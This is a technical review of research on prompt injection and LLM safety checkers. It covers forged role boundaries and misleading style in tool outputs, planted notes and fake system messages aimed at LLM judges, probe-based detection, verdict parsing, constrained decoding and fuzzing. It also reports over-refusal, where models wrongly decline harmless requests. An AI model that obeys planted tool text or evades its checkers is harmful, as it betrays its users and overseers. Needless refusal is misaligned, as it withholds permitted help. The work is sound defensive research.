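Edelman and colleagues tested current commercial models in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace for agents. They planted text in a tool's output that imitated the layout and style of a real exchange with the user. The tokenizer encoded all of it as ordinary text. Models refuse some harmful tasks no matter who asks, so the researchers also had the real user request the same tasks.

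| Model | Ratio of planted text to user | Carried out when planted text asked | Carried out when the user asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.1% | 22.0% | 34.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.9% | 43.2% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.6% | 61.7% | 66.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.2% | 47.8% | 49.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.3% | 45.2% | 46.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 103.6% | 29.7% | 28.6% |

A ratio of 100% means the model obeyed the planted text as often as it obeyed the user. The ratio for Opus 5 is within the margin of error of 100%.

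These tests let the attacker insert any characters without escaping, which AgentDojo normally doesn't allow. With AgentDojo's usual output format, the ratio for GPT-5.4 was still 87%, but the attack failed on Opus 5. With properly escaped JSON, the ratio was above 80% for both models. In simpler tests with everyday tasks, the attack's success rate ranged from 72.5% on Gemini 3.1 Pro to 100% on three of the six models.

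This seems to conflict with the finding by Zhan and colleagues that forged markers lost most of their effect when treated as ordinary text. But the two teams tested different models and used different attacks. Zhan and colleagues used one fixed block of text per model family, while Edelman and colleagues imitated a whole exchange, which gives the model several cues, so the attack loses less when one is missing.

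**Style** is one of those cues. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on identical web text placed inside each role's tags, so the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. They then applied the probes to a conversation about gardening with the model gpt-oss-20b. With correct tags, the probes assigned the model's own reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The average was 83% without any tags and 85% with everything tagged as the user's. The tags made almost no difference to how the model represented that text.

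Ye and colleagues concluded that style matters most. Edelman and colleagues got more mixed results when they asked models whether a snippet came from a tool. Some tests used misleading style with no fake boundaries, and others used fake boundaries around random web text. Fake boundaries led Gemini 3.6 Flash to wrong answers, but misleading style almost never did. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading style. The results changed with the wording of the question, so they don't support a precise ranking.

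### Can training fix it?

Edelman and colleagues trained tiny two-layer models on artificial conversations to see how a model comes to rely on one cue or another. Each role drew its tokens from its own distribution, which served as the role's style. The assistant had to reply differently to users and to tools, so its reply showed which role it had assigned to the previous message.

Training had three stages, modelled on the training of real systems:

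1. **Pretraining.** 90% of the conversations had no boundaries at all, and the rest had look-alike markers.
2. **Instruction tuning.** Every conversation had real reserved markers, and style always matched the role.
3. **Adversarial training.** In half of the conversations, one role's messages had the other role's style, and the correct reply followed the true role.

After the second stage, the models handled normal conversations and look-alike boundaries almost perfectly but made mistakes when the style was misleading. The third stage fixed those mistakes, but the models then began to follow look-alike boundaries. Attacks that combined misleading style with look-alike boundaries worked both before and after the third stage. The models' attention had shifted from the content of nearby messages to the most recent role name at the start of a message, whether or not the marker before it was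 real.

The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, a real model that had failed every test involving misleading style or look-alike boundaries. Training against misleading style raised its accuracy to 100% on new examples of that kind, but it still scored 0% on imitations of Qwen's own markers and 36% on imitations of other formats. Training against look-alike boundaries gave 100% on new look-alikes and 0% on misleading style. These figures measure how well the model identifies who wrote a snippet, and an agent that does this correctly might still obey planted text.

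Edelman and colleagues also built a detector that doesn't require retraining the model. A linear probe estimates the role the model has internally assigned to each token, and the detector compares this with the token's true role, which the serving software always has. It raises an alarm if the probe classifies any part of a tool's output as something else.

The researchers first asked the model who had written each passage. This caught every injection on Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B until they added a line to the planted text that told the model how to answer. Asking then caught 0% of injections on Gemma and 25% on Qwen, while the probes still caught all of them.

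The probes worked best when the researchers trained them on conversations made of random tokens, which have no style to learn from. On both models, they could detect over 99% of the injections that had worked, with no false alarms on the test data. But they can't detect an injection that persuades the model without imitating another role. The planted texts were designed to mislead the models, and an attacker who knew about the probes might design text to evade them.

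### Is the format at fault, or the reader?

One explanation is that the format is at fault because it mixes rules with untrusted text and leaves the model to separate them, which goes against LangSec principles. The remedy would be a different format, perhaps with separate channels for instructions and data, as in the StruQ defence. The rival explanation is that the format is simple and the model has learned to read it badly. Edelman and colleagues take this view, describing the failures as bad generalisation, in which a model does well on data like its training data and fails on anything too different.

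When a tokenizer turns untrusted text into real reserved tokens, the fault clearly lies in the format, or at least in how operators implement it, because even a model that parsed the format perfectly could not distinguish the injected boundary from a legitimate one. Better encoding prevents this without retraining the model.

Poor generalisation explains the remaining failures better than limited capacity does. With correct encoding, the boundaries follow one of the simplest grammars, and a two-layer network can identify them without error. Commercial models with far more capacity still misidentify them. LangSec's usual objection to complex input languages doesn't apply to boundaries this simple, although it may apply to the free text inside them.

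The format may still encourage bad generalisation. Style, layout and position nearly always match the text's true role, so a model can do well in training by relying on them instead of learning the exact rule. Nobody can inspect a large model and verify which rule it learned, so a designer who needs a guarantee has to get it from the software around the model.

A useful test would be to train one model against both misleading style and look-alike boundaries, then try new kinds of attack on it. If the model resisted them, that would suggest the format is good enough. Edelman and colleagues accept that such training may solve the problem in future models, but they consider it brittle to keep adding edge cases one after another.

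Reading roles correctly may not be enough. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, and one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, followed the system message in only 10% of the cases where it conflicted with the user. The researchers could still read a signal in the model's internal activity of how it was resolving the conflict.

### What carries over to checkers?

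Zhan et al. and Edelman et al. both tested agents, and their percentages don't transfer to checkers. A checker calls no tools. In Triton AI's script, the review arrives as a user message, so an attacker would gain nothing by imitating the user and would have to imitate the policy or the checker's own answer. Many checkers also receive their input in the same layout every time, and they could learn either the right boundary or just another shortcut from it.

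The encoding problem does carry over, because it arises in the serving software before the model runs. A developer who runs an open checker can encode the review separately, as for an agent. In Zhan and colleagues' survey, the standard option missed no markers in the gpt-oss models, so it should also work for gpt-oss-safeguard if that model has the same tokenizer settings. The argument about training also carries over, because if a checker's training data contains no look-alike boundaries, nothing in it favours the exact rule.

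Where the policy appears may also matter, since it usually comes before the review. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 14 open models on conflicting instructions. When a policy at the start of the system message conflicted with later lines, every Qwen model followed the later lines in most cases. When gpt-oss acted, it followed the policy in most cases.

A checker and the model it protects can also read the same text differently, because each has its own template and often its own tokenizer.

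More direct evidence comes from LLM judges, which compare answers and return a verdict in a fixed format. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, planted text in the worse of two answers and counted how many correct verdicts it reversed. The planted text included notes addressed to the evaluator and fake system messages. Every judge had instructions to ignore claims about grading.

| Judges | Note to the evaluator | Fake system message |
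|---|---|---|
| Four generative judges from Anthropic and OpenAI | 0.4–2.3% | 0–1.4% |
| 14 decision models, choosing between two options | 0–49.0% | 0–8.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, a small generative judge | 77.3% | 42.8% |

The larger generative judges often became more accurate when the note was present. Claude Haiku 5.5 rose from 75% to 88%, apparently because it counted the note against the answer that contained it. Limiting a model to a fixed set of answers didn't reliably protect it, since five decision models were about as robust as the large generative judges and the other nine were much worse. Subramanian wrote the planted passages for this study and didn't tune them against each judge, so a determined attacker would probably do better.

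## What happens when a checker's verdict does not fit its schema?

The verdict parser has to turn a checker's answer into allow or block, and it needs a rule for answers it can't read. Published parsers differ a good deal in both respects. Much of the evidence on how often verdicts are unreadable comes from LLM judges, which grade other models' answers and have the same parsing problem as safety checkers.

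### How do published parsers read a verdict?

NeMo Guardrails is NVIDIA's open-source library for adding checks to a chatbot. It works with many guard models, so it includes several verdict parsers. The most general one, `is_content_safe`, looks for keywords. According to NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.llm.output_parsers*, "safe" or "no" in the answer means the content is safe, and "unsafe" or "yes" means it isn't.

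The documentation lists "safe" first but doesn't specify the order in which to test for the two words. Because "unsafe" contains "safe", a plain text search that tested for "safe" first would read every "unsafe" as safe, so working code has to test for "unsafe" first or compare whole words. NVIDIA does document the priority for a similar parser in another toolkit. That parser looks for both words anywhere in the answer and treats the answer as unsafe if both appear. If it finds neither, it checks whether the guard model has implicitly refused.

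The alternative to keyword matching is an exact recognizer. Take two invented parsers for a checker that should answer either `safe` or `unsafe`:

| Model's answer | Keyword parser that tests "unsafe" first | Exact recognizer |
|---|---|---|
| `safe` | Allow | Allow |
| `unsafe` | Block | Block |
| `Verdict: unsafe` | Block | No verdict |
| `I can't call this safe` | Allow | No verdict |
| Empty | No verdict | No verdict |

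The exact recognizer accepts only two strings, while the keyword parser accepts infinitely many. Keyword matching recovers a sound verdict preceded by an unwanted label, but it also treats a sentence that plainly means "unsafe" as permission. It seldom reports a missing verdict, so a developer who uses it may never learn how often the model's output breaks the format. An exact recognizer triggers the rule for missing verdicts often enough to affect the whole checker's behavior.

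NVIDIA's own guard models have stricter formats. One returns a JSON object with a field for the safety of the user's prompt, another for the chatbot's reply if there is one, and a list of violated categories. For a newer guard that reasons before it answers, the library removes the reasoning and looks for the value "harmful" or "unharmful". If it can't extract a value, it returns "harmful".

In NeMo Guardrails' fact-checking function, a safe default can become an unsafe one. The function asks a model whether evidence supports a chatbot's answer, and "yes" means that it does. But the parser, `is_content_safe`, treats "yes" as a reason to block, so the library reverses the parser's result. The parser turns "yes" into "unsafe", and the reversal turns that into a score of 1.0, which means the answer passes.

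The parser also returns "unsafe" for an empty reply. That is the cautious result for most checks, but fact-checking reverses the result, which would turn an empty reply into a pass. NVIDIA's *LLM Self-Check* explains that the fact-checking code therefore has a separate rule that gives empty output a score of 0.0. The parser's documentation is inconsistent about the reversal. It describes the result as inverted but pairs "False" with 0.0 and "True" with 1.0, which is not an inversion, and it describes "False" as safe a few lines before defining "True" as safe. A developer who wrote a new check from that note could easily swap safe and unsafe.

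When Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail blocks content because it finds no verdict, it also sets a `parse_failure` flag and returns the model's full output, according to *gpt-oss-safeguard*. This flag lets an operator count unreadable answers separately from violations, which isn't possible if a parser returns only "harmful" in both cases.

*PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) describes a checker that stops programmers from sending passwords or confidential data to a coding agent. The checker uses the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model and expects a JSON object with the decision ALLOW, BLOCK or REVIEW. Its stated rule is to block the prompt on any failure, including invalid JSON, an unrecognized decision, a network error, or no answer within ten seconds. The reasoning is that a leaked password can't be recalled, while a wrongly blocked prompt only annoys a developer.

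### Block or allow when there is no verdict?

Suppose a fraction *h* of the items with unreadable verdicts are harmful. Letting a harmful item through costs *M*, and blocking a harmless one costs *B*. Failing closed is cheaper when

*h* × *M* > (1 − *h*) × *B*

If 1 in 100 unreadable verdicts concerns a fake review, blocking is better only if a published fake harms the shop more than 99 times as much as a suppressed honest review, which it won't for many shops. If the items are commands that might delete a database, *M* is so large that blocking is clearly better.

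An attacker who can write text that makes the checker's answer unreadable raises *h*, because harmful items will then be common among the failures even if they are rare overall. The model scanner Picklescan had this problem when it reported zero infected files after an error. A checker that faces deliberate attacks should therefore fail closed, even where the ordinary base rate would justify letting items through.

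The share of verdicts that are unreadable determines how much harm either rule does, but not which rule does less. PolicyGuard reports enough data to estimate that harm. On its final test of 927 prompts, only 834 answers (89.9%) were valid JSON. The stated design requires blocking the other 93, but the evaluation recovered their verdicts with a more tolerant parser. The published block rate is 96.5% on sensitive prompts, counting those sent for review, and the false-alarm rate is 3.0% on harmless ones.

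If malformed answers were equally common for both kinds of prompt, the strict rule would have raised the block rate only to about 96.8%, but the false-alarm rate to about 13%. So the design described in the paper would interrupt developers roughly four times as often as the system that produced the results, while catching almost nothing extra. Park and colleagues could reasonably keep the tolerant parser, but then a malformed answer would no longer trigger an automatic block.

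Reasoning models create a further availability problem because they spend tokens on reasoning before they write a verdict, and the software cuts them off at a fixed limit. In release 0.17.0 of NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's content-safety check limited the guard model to three tokens by default, which is enough for a one-word answer but not for reasoning. The default is now 1,024, and NVIDIA's *Content Safety* advises developers to set a limit that fits both the reasoning and the verdict. If the reasoning uses up all the tokens, the model returns nothing, the library logs a warning, and the parser typically treats the content as unsafe. Complicated but harmless text may well need the longest reasoning, so a limit that is too low could block honest users.

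Developers can also pass the item to a person or another system. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) evaluates a cascade in which a second judge takes over when the first has low confidence. An invalid first answer always goes to the second judge, and an invalid answer from the second counts as an error. An answer is invalid if it lacks a field, uses a label outside the permitted set, gives probabilities that don't add up to 1 within a tolerance of 0.025, or gives a verdict that differs from the label it rated most probable. A schema normally can't catch the last of these faults, where the answer contradicts itself.

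Escalation adds one call per failure, which is little overhead if failures are rare. The developer still has to decide what happens when the second judge fails too.

### How often do verdicts fail to parse?

Reported rates range from most answers to almost none, and the causes are often mundane.

Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, asked two judges to compare pairs of answers and reply in plain text with A, B or "tie". About 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies had no readable verdict, against about 0% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. The Gemini replies had exceeded a 4,096-token limit, which cut off the verdict at the end. A normal explanation takes only a few hundred tokens, so Ayyagari attributes the failures to a known fault in which a model repeats the same text until something stops it. The model's reasoning allowance had also been set to the minimum, and Ayyagari expects that a normal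 allowance would probably remove the problem, so the 24% is a poor guide to Gemini 2.5 Pro in ordinary use.

When Ayyagari had the provider enforce a schema, at least 99.8% of verdicts were valid for every judge on every benchmark. The schema alone can't explain this, because a model can still repeat itself inside a quoted string until it reaches the output limit. Ayyagari suggests that enforcement also steers the model away from repetition.

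Small open models can often fail to produce a usable verdict. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *aipsy-judge*, wanted a judge that runs on local hardware and grades how safely chatbots respond to people in distress. They tested seven open models with the same prompt, parser and number of retries they had used for three commercial models. Each judge had to write its reasoning and then a JSON object. Llama 3.1 8B produced a usable object for 22% of items, Mistral Nemo for 47% and Gemma 2 9B for 56%.

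Three of the other four wrote clean JSON but gave nearly everything a high score, and they recognized between 0% and 2% of the unsafe replies. Only one of the seven, a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, both followed the format and used the lower end of the scale. A developer who chose a checker by its parse rate could easily have picked one that approves almost everything.

The cause can also be a harmless wrapper. Models often put JSON inside a Markdown code block, which adds a line before and after it. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) reports a local test in which a strict parser rejected 211 of 612 verdicts for this reason alone. The wording of the grading criteria made a large difference, with 188 of 306 verdicts rejected under a neutral version and 23 of 306 under a strict one. Someone who edits only the policy text could therefore unintentionally change how often the checker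 fails.

*Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) reports a similar result for a wider range of models. Those with at least 1.5 billion parameters reliably included the requested JSON somewhere in their output, but only a few consistently returned only the JSON. The study therefore made its parser more permissive.

A missing field is harder to notice than broken JSON. Keeman and Keeman trained the Gemma 4 model to give six scores and then state whether the user was in crisis. On nearly every item, the first trained version closed the JSON object after the sixth score and left out the crisis field. Its agreement with the training target on crises fell from 0.65 to 0.03, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Moving the field away from the end of the object raised agreement to 0.84 in the next version.

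A general JSON reader would accept the shortened object. If the program then treated the missing field as "no crisis", it would fail open on the most important signal, and the failure would not appear in a log of JSON errors. A schema that marks the field as required prevents this.

How an operator compresses a model can affect whether its output parses. When Keeman and Keeman stored the trained model's weights at about four bits each to save memory, about 16% of its outputs stopped partway through the JSON. At eight bits, 99.7% were clean. An operator who compresses a published checker can't assume that the published parse rate still applies.

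### Why do these failures go unnoticed?

An evaluation usually converts each answer into a score and keeps only the score. If the parser drops or misreads an answer, the score makes the model look worse than it is, or sometimes better.

*Aletheia* (2026), which trained models to judge which of several programs is correct, shows how unreadable verdicts can inflate a score. On average, only 43% of one small model's answers contained a readable verdict, because the model often never stopped writing. It still scored high on one of the study's two measures, because that measure counted an unreadable answer as a tie between the candidates. On the other measure, which counted an unreadable answer as a failure, the model scored below random guessing.

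Errors in the opposite direction are common too. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks and found one that stopped generation at the first line break. Qwen3.6 puts a line break in its reasoning, so it was cut off before it had written any answer. With the stopping rule fixed, enough room for the reasoning, and a parser that skipped it, the model's score rose by 85.9 percentage points.

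They also ran different answer parsers on the same stored outputs, so any difference in score came from the parser. The choice of parser changed the scores of eight of the ten models. The median gap was 1.3 points, but the largest was 79.7. An average over many models would hide a parser that works for most of them and fails completely for one.

*Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) reports results from two parsers. The strict parser requires the exact label before the decision, while the tolerant one also accepts a few equivalents that models often write. For some combinations of model and task, the two results differed by 100 points. Aggarwal keeps unreadable answers in the total and drops only calls that failed before the model answered. If unreadable answers were dropped, a checker could look accurate because it gave no readable answer in the difficult cases.

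*When the Ruler is Broken* (2026), a study of LLMs that classify security logs, concludes that because these errors are silent, an evaluator can detect them only by reading raw outputs and comparing them with what the parser expects. Few researchers do this routinely. The study's 50 test examples are too few to estimate failure rates for particular kinds of attack, but a handful of raw outputs is enough for an evaluator to notice that they don't match the parser's rules.

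### How does constrained decoding prevent malformed verdicts?

A developer can prevent the model from writing a malformed verdict by using constrained decoding, which excludes at each step any token that would break a given grammar.

A language model generates text by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary and then choosing one. Let *y* be the text it has written so far. The constraint engine works out the set *A*(*y*) of permitted tokens. A token belongs to the set if adding it to *y* leaves at least one way to finish a valid string. The engine gives every other token a probability of zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1:

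*p*′(*t*) = *p*(*t*) / *Z* if *t* is in *A*(*y*), and 0 otherwise

Here *p*(*t*) is the model's original probability for the token *t*, and *Z* is the sum of the original probabilities of the permitted tokens. The model then selects a token using the new probabilities, and the engine repeats the process for the next token.

*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) describes how two popular engines constrain decoding. Outlines turns a schema into a finite-state machine and uses the current state to look up which tokens can follow. XGrammar compiles the schema into a grammar and uses one bit per token to mark it as permitted or forbidden. In Chavan's tests, XGrammar took 4 to 8 milliseconds to prepare a schema and slowed most models by less than 4%. Outlines took an average of two to five seconds per schema, depending on the model, and usually slowed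 generation by 9% to 13%. A checker uses the same schema for every item, so it can prepare the schema once.

The technique fits LangSec's advice that both ends of a connection should share a grammar. The same grammar can limit what the model writes and define what the verdict parser accepts.

Constrained decoding can also hide a malfunction, as Shieldstral's two-token score can. Suppose the only permitted verdicts are "block" and "allow", each a single token. For some review, the model gives "block" a probability of 0.02, "allow" 0.01, and everything else 0.97. The permitted tokens have a total of *Z* = 0.03, so the rescaled probabilities are

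- block: 0.02 / 0.03 = 0.67
- allow: 0.01 / 0.03 = 0.33

The program receives a well-formed "block" with an apparent confidence of 67%, even though the model was barely answering the question and may have been about to refuse or continue the review.

*Unread or Unenforced?* reports running into this problem. The study read verdicts by comparing the model's scores for "safe" and "unsafe" at the point where the answer should begin. One of its two guards writes two line breaks before its verdict, so neither label had appreciable probability at that point. The comparison still picked a label every time, which made the guard appear to block nothing when it actually blocked almost everything.

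They now report the average total probability of the two labels (*Z* in the formula) and treat a value well below 1 as a format failure. Any operator with access to the model's probabilities can do the same. In the review example, rejecting verdicts with *Z* below, say, 0.5 would have caught the problem. The threshold is a judgement call, and some commercial services don't supply the probabilities.

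**Retrying** until an answer parses can greatly change how often a checker blocks. Suppose a checker must answer either `allow`, or `block` followed by a category code. It begins with `block` 60% of the time, but in nine out of ten of those cases it adds an explanation, which the schema forbids. When it begins with `allow`, it always follows the format. Valid blocks then make up 6% of all answers and valid allows 40%, so a program that keeps sampling until it gets a valid answer blocks 6/46, or 13%, of the time.

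Constrained decoding would block 60% of the time, because the model generates `block` first and the engine then requires a code. Retrying favours whichever verdict is easier to format, so a format that requires more detail for a block than for an allow will tend to favour allowing. This distortion disappears if the model always picks its most probable token, but then a retry usually repeats the same malformed answer. A retry may also change a verdict by chance. Even with settings meant to make the output repeatable, Ayyagari's judges changed between 0.13% and 9.7% of their verdicts between identical runs.

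### Can every schema be enforced?

A constrained-decoding engine can enforce only the parts of the schema language it supports. JSONSchemaBench (Geng et al., 2025) tested six engines on schemas collected from real software, and the best engine supported about twice as many schemas as the worst.

*ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026) reports newer figures for schemas that people wrote to extract information from web pages. GPT-5.6 rejected only two schemas as invalid. With Claude, the provider rejected the schema in 245 of about 2,760 calls, but many other calls hit rate limits and did not show whether the schema would be accepted. The rejection rate was 18.8% among the 1,301 calls in which the provider clearly accepted or rejected the schema.

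The rejection rate rose from 4.5% for the simplest group of schemas to 91% for the most complex. Just over half of the rejections involved limits on size or compilation, and most of the others involved an unsupported way of specifying extra fields. A verdict with two labels and a category is about as simple as a schema gets, so these limits should seldom affect a safety checker, but they are a practical reason for developers to keep the schema that simple.

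A provider can accept a schema without enforcing it. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested several providers with prompts that asked for output the schema didn't allow, so an answer would be valid only if the provider enforced the schema. With one of Google's schema settings, all 20 answers conformed when requests were sent one at a time, but none of the 20 did in batch mode, which processes many requests together at a lower priority. Another Google setting worked in both modes, as did the settings tested from Anthropic and OpenAI.

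Twenty failures in a row show that the batch service ignored the setting, though 20 successes can't rule out an occasional failure. An ordinary prompt that asked for the right format might never have revealed the problem, because the model would usually have produced it anyway. A checker that reviews live messages one at a time and works through a backlog in batches could therefore need its strict parser in only one of the two modes. The parser takes almost no time to run, so there is little reason to leave it out of either.

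### When the verdict is valid but wrong

Chavan measured separately whether constrained decoding makes answers valid and whether it makes them correct. He tested five small models on 14 tasks, such as extracting receipt items or calling software functions. None of the tasks involved safety.

| Model | Valid without constraints | Valid with constraints | Content correct without constraints | Content correct with XGrammar |
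|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 92.9% | 100% | 87.1% | 94.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 78.6% | 100% | 77.1% | 98.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.6% | 100% | 77.7% | 99.1% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92.9% | 100% | 92.9% | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Each task accounts for about seven percentage points, so a model with 92.9% validity failed only one task. Some of the errors were prices written as text, with quotation marks around the number. The numbers were right, and constrained decoding fixed all of these errors. A quoted 1 would also make Triton AI's script let a violation through, so constraining that one field would remove the fault.

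Constrained decoding did not prevent other errors. One task required two function calls, one to search the web and one to send an email. Qwen3-0.6B made only the search call, with or without constraints, because one call was enough to satisfy the schema. Under XGrammar, Llama-3.2-1B made both calls and got full marks, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5.", which satisfied the schema because that field only had to contain some text.

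Tightening a schema can make output look more complete without improving it. If a checker's schema requires a reason for every block, the model will always supply one, whether or not that reason affected the verdict.

Sometimes a checker's reason and verdict disagree, a problem that *ConsisGuard* addresses. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to fail any response that asked the user for more context. The model correctly explained that one response asked follow-up questions and so failed the first step, but then set `criteria_met` to true, so the valid object recorded a pass. GPT-6 Luna, on its lowest reasoning setting, also passed the response but returned only a score, so nobody could tell what had gone wrong.

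A schema that leaves no room for an explanation may also make the judgement worse. Aggarwal trained a small model to decline questions that nobody can answer in advance, such as whether a share price will rise. The model kept declining them when the answer format had a place for reasoning, and all 528 of those responses included reasoning. When the format had no such place, none of the 288 responses included reasoning, and the model no longer declined such questions reliably. The study tested one 3-billion-parameter model on a narrow task, and larger models that reason before they start the formatted answer may not be affected.

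The order of the fields matters because a model generates text from left to right, so an explanation can influence the verdict only if it comes first. Ayyagari's schema used that order. However, putting the verdict last means it is lost first if the output reaches its token limit, so a developer who uses this order has to leave enough room for both fields.

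## What has fuzzing found in LLM safety checkers so far?

Much of the published work on fuzzing LLMs uses no grammar, and much of it tests chatbots, not safety checkers. The typical tool has another language model rewrite existing prompts. It keeps the loop of a mutation-based fuzzer but lacks two advantages of a grammar. A grammar defines every possible test, so a tester can measure how much of that set has been covered, which Crump and colleagues call grammar coverage. The grammar also guarantees the form of each test, whereas a model that rephrases a sentence may change its meaning.

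At least one public study has applied a grammar to structured checkers. *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (Kanwat, 2026) used a finite grammar to generate inputs for five guard models. For each model, at least one family of inputs caused it to miss over 93% of the harmful items it normally flags.

That study is about how models read their input. Von Hippel and Miyazono suggested fuzzing output contracts in 2025, but nobody seems to have done this for safety checkers. The closest work is the schema-enforcement test in *Agreement Without Alignment*, which was a spot check of 20 requests per setting rather than a fuzzing campaign.

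Researchers have made more progress with the ordinary code around models. *ToFu* (2026) fuzzes the tools that LLMs call. It generates calls that fit each tool's schema, uses code coverage to guide how it changes them, and looks for cases where the tool doesn't do what it is supposed to, even if nothing crashes.

### TEAIS and property-based testing

Property-based testing automatically searches for inputs that break a stated property. In Anthropic's example, a program that writes data as JSON and reads it back should recover the original data.

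*Testing and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Lintilhac, Ackerman and Cybenko, 2024) brought this approach to the LangSec workshop under the name TEAIS (Test and Evaluation of AI Systems). The paper presents TEAIS as a way to assess LLMs, but its worked example is a classifier that detects malware in PDF files. The example tests whether the classifier is monotone. For a classifier that describes each file by yes/no features, such as whether it contains a script, this means that changing a feature from "no" to "yes" never changes the verdict from "malicious" to "harmless". If the classifier isn't monotone, an attacker may be able to disguise a malicious file by adding something to it.

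Thirty features allow over a billion possible lists, too many to check conveniently one by one. A simple tester picks a list at random, changes one feature and compares the two verdicts. If 1% of such pairs broke the rule, 300 random pairs would include at least one violation about 95% of the time. The tester in TEAIS is more elaborate, but both work much like mutation fuzzers and give a probability rather than a proof. Lintilhac and his co-authors call their results preliminary.

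This property is hard to apply to free text because adding words can change the correct verdict. For example, a threat in a kettle review may break a shop's rules, but the same threat may be acceptable if the reviewer explains that the seller sent it to them.

The same three researchers also wrote a guide to testing language models. Cybenko, Ackerman and Lintilhac (2024), in *TEL'M*, ask testers to define the task, the property and how to measure it before they design and run an experiment. They complain that many published tests use too few samples and give no margin of error. Hoeffding's inequality gives a safe sample size. To measure a failure rate to within *ε* with confidence 1 − *α*, a tester needs

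*n* ≥ ln(2/*α*) / (2*ε*²)

random tests. For a margin of 5 percentage points either way at 95% confidence, that is 738 tests. For a margin of 1 point, it is 18,445.

The formula assumes that the tests are a random sample of the inputs the system will receive in use. A fuzzer searches for inputs that cause failures, so the share of its tests that fail does not estimate how often a checker fails in practice.

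### ORFuzz and harmless requests

Most fuzzing of LLM safety looks for harmful requests that get through. In *ORFUZZ*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for over-refusal, in which a model refuses a harmless request on safety grounds, such as a programmer's question about how to kill (stop) a Python process. They tested five small chat models, all now old, and no structured checkers. However, a checker that blocks an honest review makes the same kind of mistake.

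They began by asking 20 people to rate 2,500 query-answer pairs, made up of 500 queries answered by each of the five models. The participants considered about half of the sampled queries that OR-Bench, a popular benchmark for over-refusal, labels harmless to be harmful. The participants split evenly over a request for help making a convincing replica of a university degree as a prop. A tester who trusted the benchmark's labels would have counted many reasonable refusals as errors.

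ORFuzz starts with queries that models have wrongly refused and has an LLM rewrite them. Some rewrites shorten or rephrase the query, some add alarming words, and some change the setting. To choose the next query or type of rewrite, ORFuzz gives each option a score,

score = *r*/*n* + √(2 ln *t* / *n*)

where *r* is the option's total reward so far, *n* is how often ORFuzz has tried it, and *t* is the total number of tries. The first term favours options that have worked well, and the second favours ones it has rarely tried. The LLM also revises its own rewriting instructions in light of the results. Without this step, the average success rate fell from 6.98% to 3.16%.

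One of the comparison datasets amounts to a very small grammar, though nothing else here involves one. It combines four templates for harmless tasks, such as counting the words in a sentence, with 520 harmful phrases to make 2,080 queries. In the sample that people rated, Llama 3.1 wrongly refused 87% of queries and Mistral 27%. Zhang and colleagues object that four templates offer little variety. The high refusal rates show that the templates exposed a real weakness, but most of the queries exposed the same one.

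ORFuzz uses two LLM judges as its oracle. One predicts whether people would consider a query harmful, and the other predicts whether they would consider it answered. The team trained these judges because people couldn't rate every new query, since participants spent an average of eight hours on the survey. The target model labels whether its own refusal was about safety. The trained judges reached F1 scores of 0.86 for harmfulness and 0.97 for answers, while no general-purpose model scored above 0.64 on either.

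The harmfulness score may be too high. Each query appeared in five rated pairs, and the team split the pairs at random into training and test data. Unless the team removed repeated queries, nearly every test query also appeared in the training data with another model's answer.

ORFuzz generated 450 queries for each target model. On average, the judges counted 6.98% of them as over-refusals, or about 31 per model, with a range from 1.33% for Phi-3.5 to 16% for Llama 3.1. The best rival method averaged 1.91%. When failures are this rare, even a good judge's mistakes can distort the count. Suppose 200 of the 450 queries are harmful and the model rightly refuses them. A judge that labels 5% of those as harmless would add 10 false over-refusals. ORFuzz also uses the judges' scores as its reward, so it may learn to find queries that the judges get wrong.

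The team then built a benchmark from 1,855 generated queries that at least three of the five models had wrongly refused. Ten models wrongly refused an average of 63.56% of these queries. But the ten include the original five, which would average at least 60% because of how the queries were selected, if they answered as they did before. The 63.56% is therefore a poor estimate of how often users of these models meet a wrongful refusal, though the benchmark is useful for comparing models or checking a fix.

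### Does a verdict survive a reworded policy?

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested something much closer to a structured safety checker. Their judges read a record of an AI agent's actions and a written policy, then return "safe" or "unsafe" in JSON. The researchers kept the record fixed and changed the policy. They expected a trustworthy judge to meet three principles:

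- Rewriting the policy without changing its meaning should not change the verdict.
- Making the policy more lenient should change verdicts, and only from unsafe to safe.
- Any remaining instability should be concentrated in cases where people disagree.

The second principle catches judges that ignore the policy altogether, since they would pass the first one perfectly.

An LLM wrote the new policies by applying fixed types of change. Three were meant to preserve the meaning: rearranging a sentence's grammar, substituting synonyms, and moving exceptions to the front. Two others deliberately shifted the emphasis. The rewrites are systematic, but they aren't generated from a formal grammar or guided by feedback.

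To allow for verdicts that change between identical runs, Weng and colleagues ran each original prompt three times and calculated

excess flip rate = share of verdicts changed by a rewrite − share that differ between identical runs

Without the subtraction, GPT-5.4-mini would have looked like the least stable judge. Equivalent rewrites appeared to change 7–9% of its verdicts, but 6.8% changed between identical runs.

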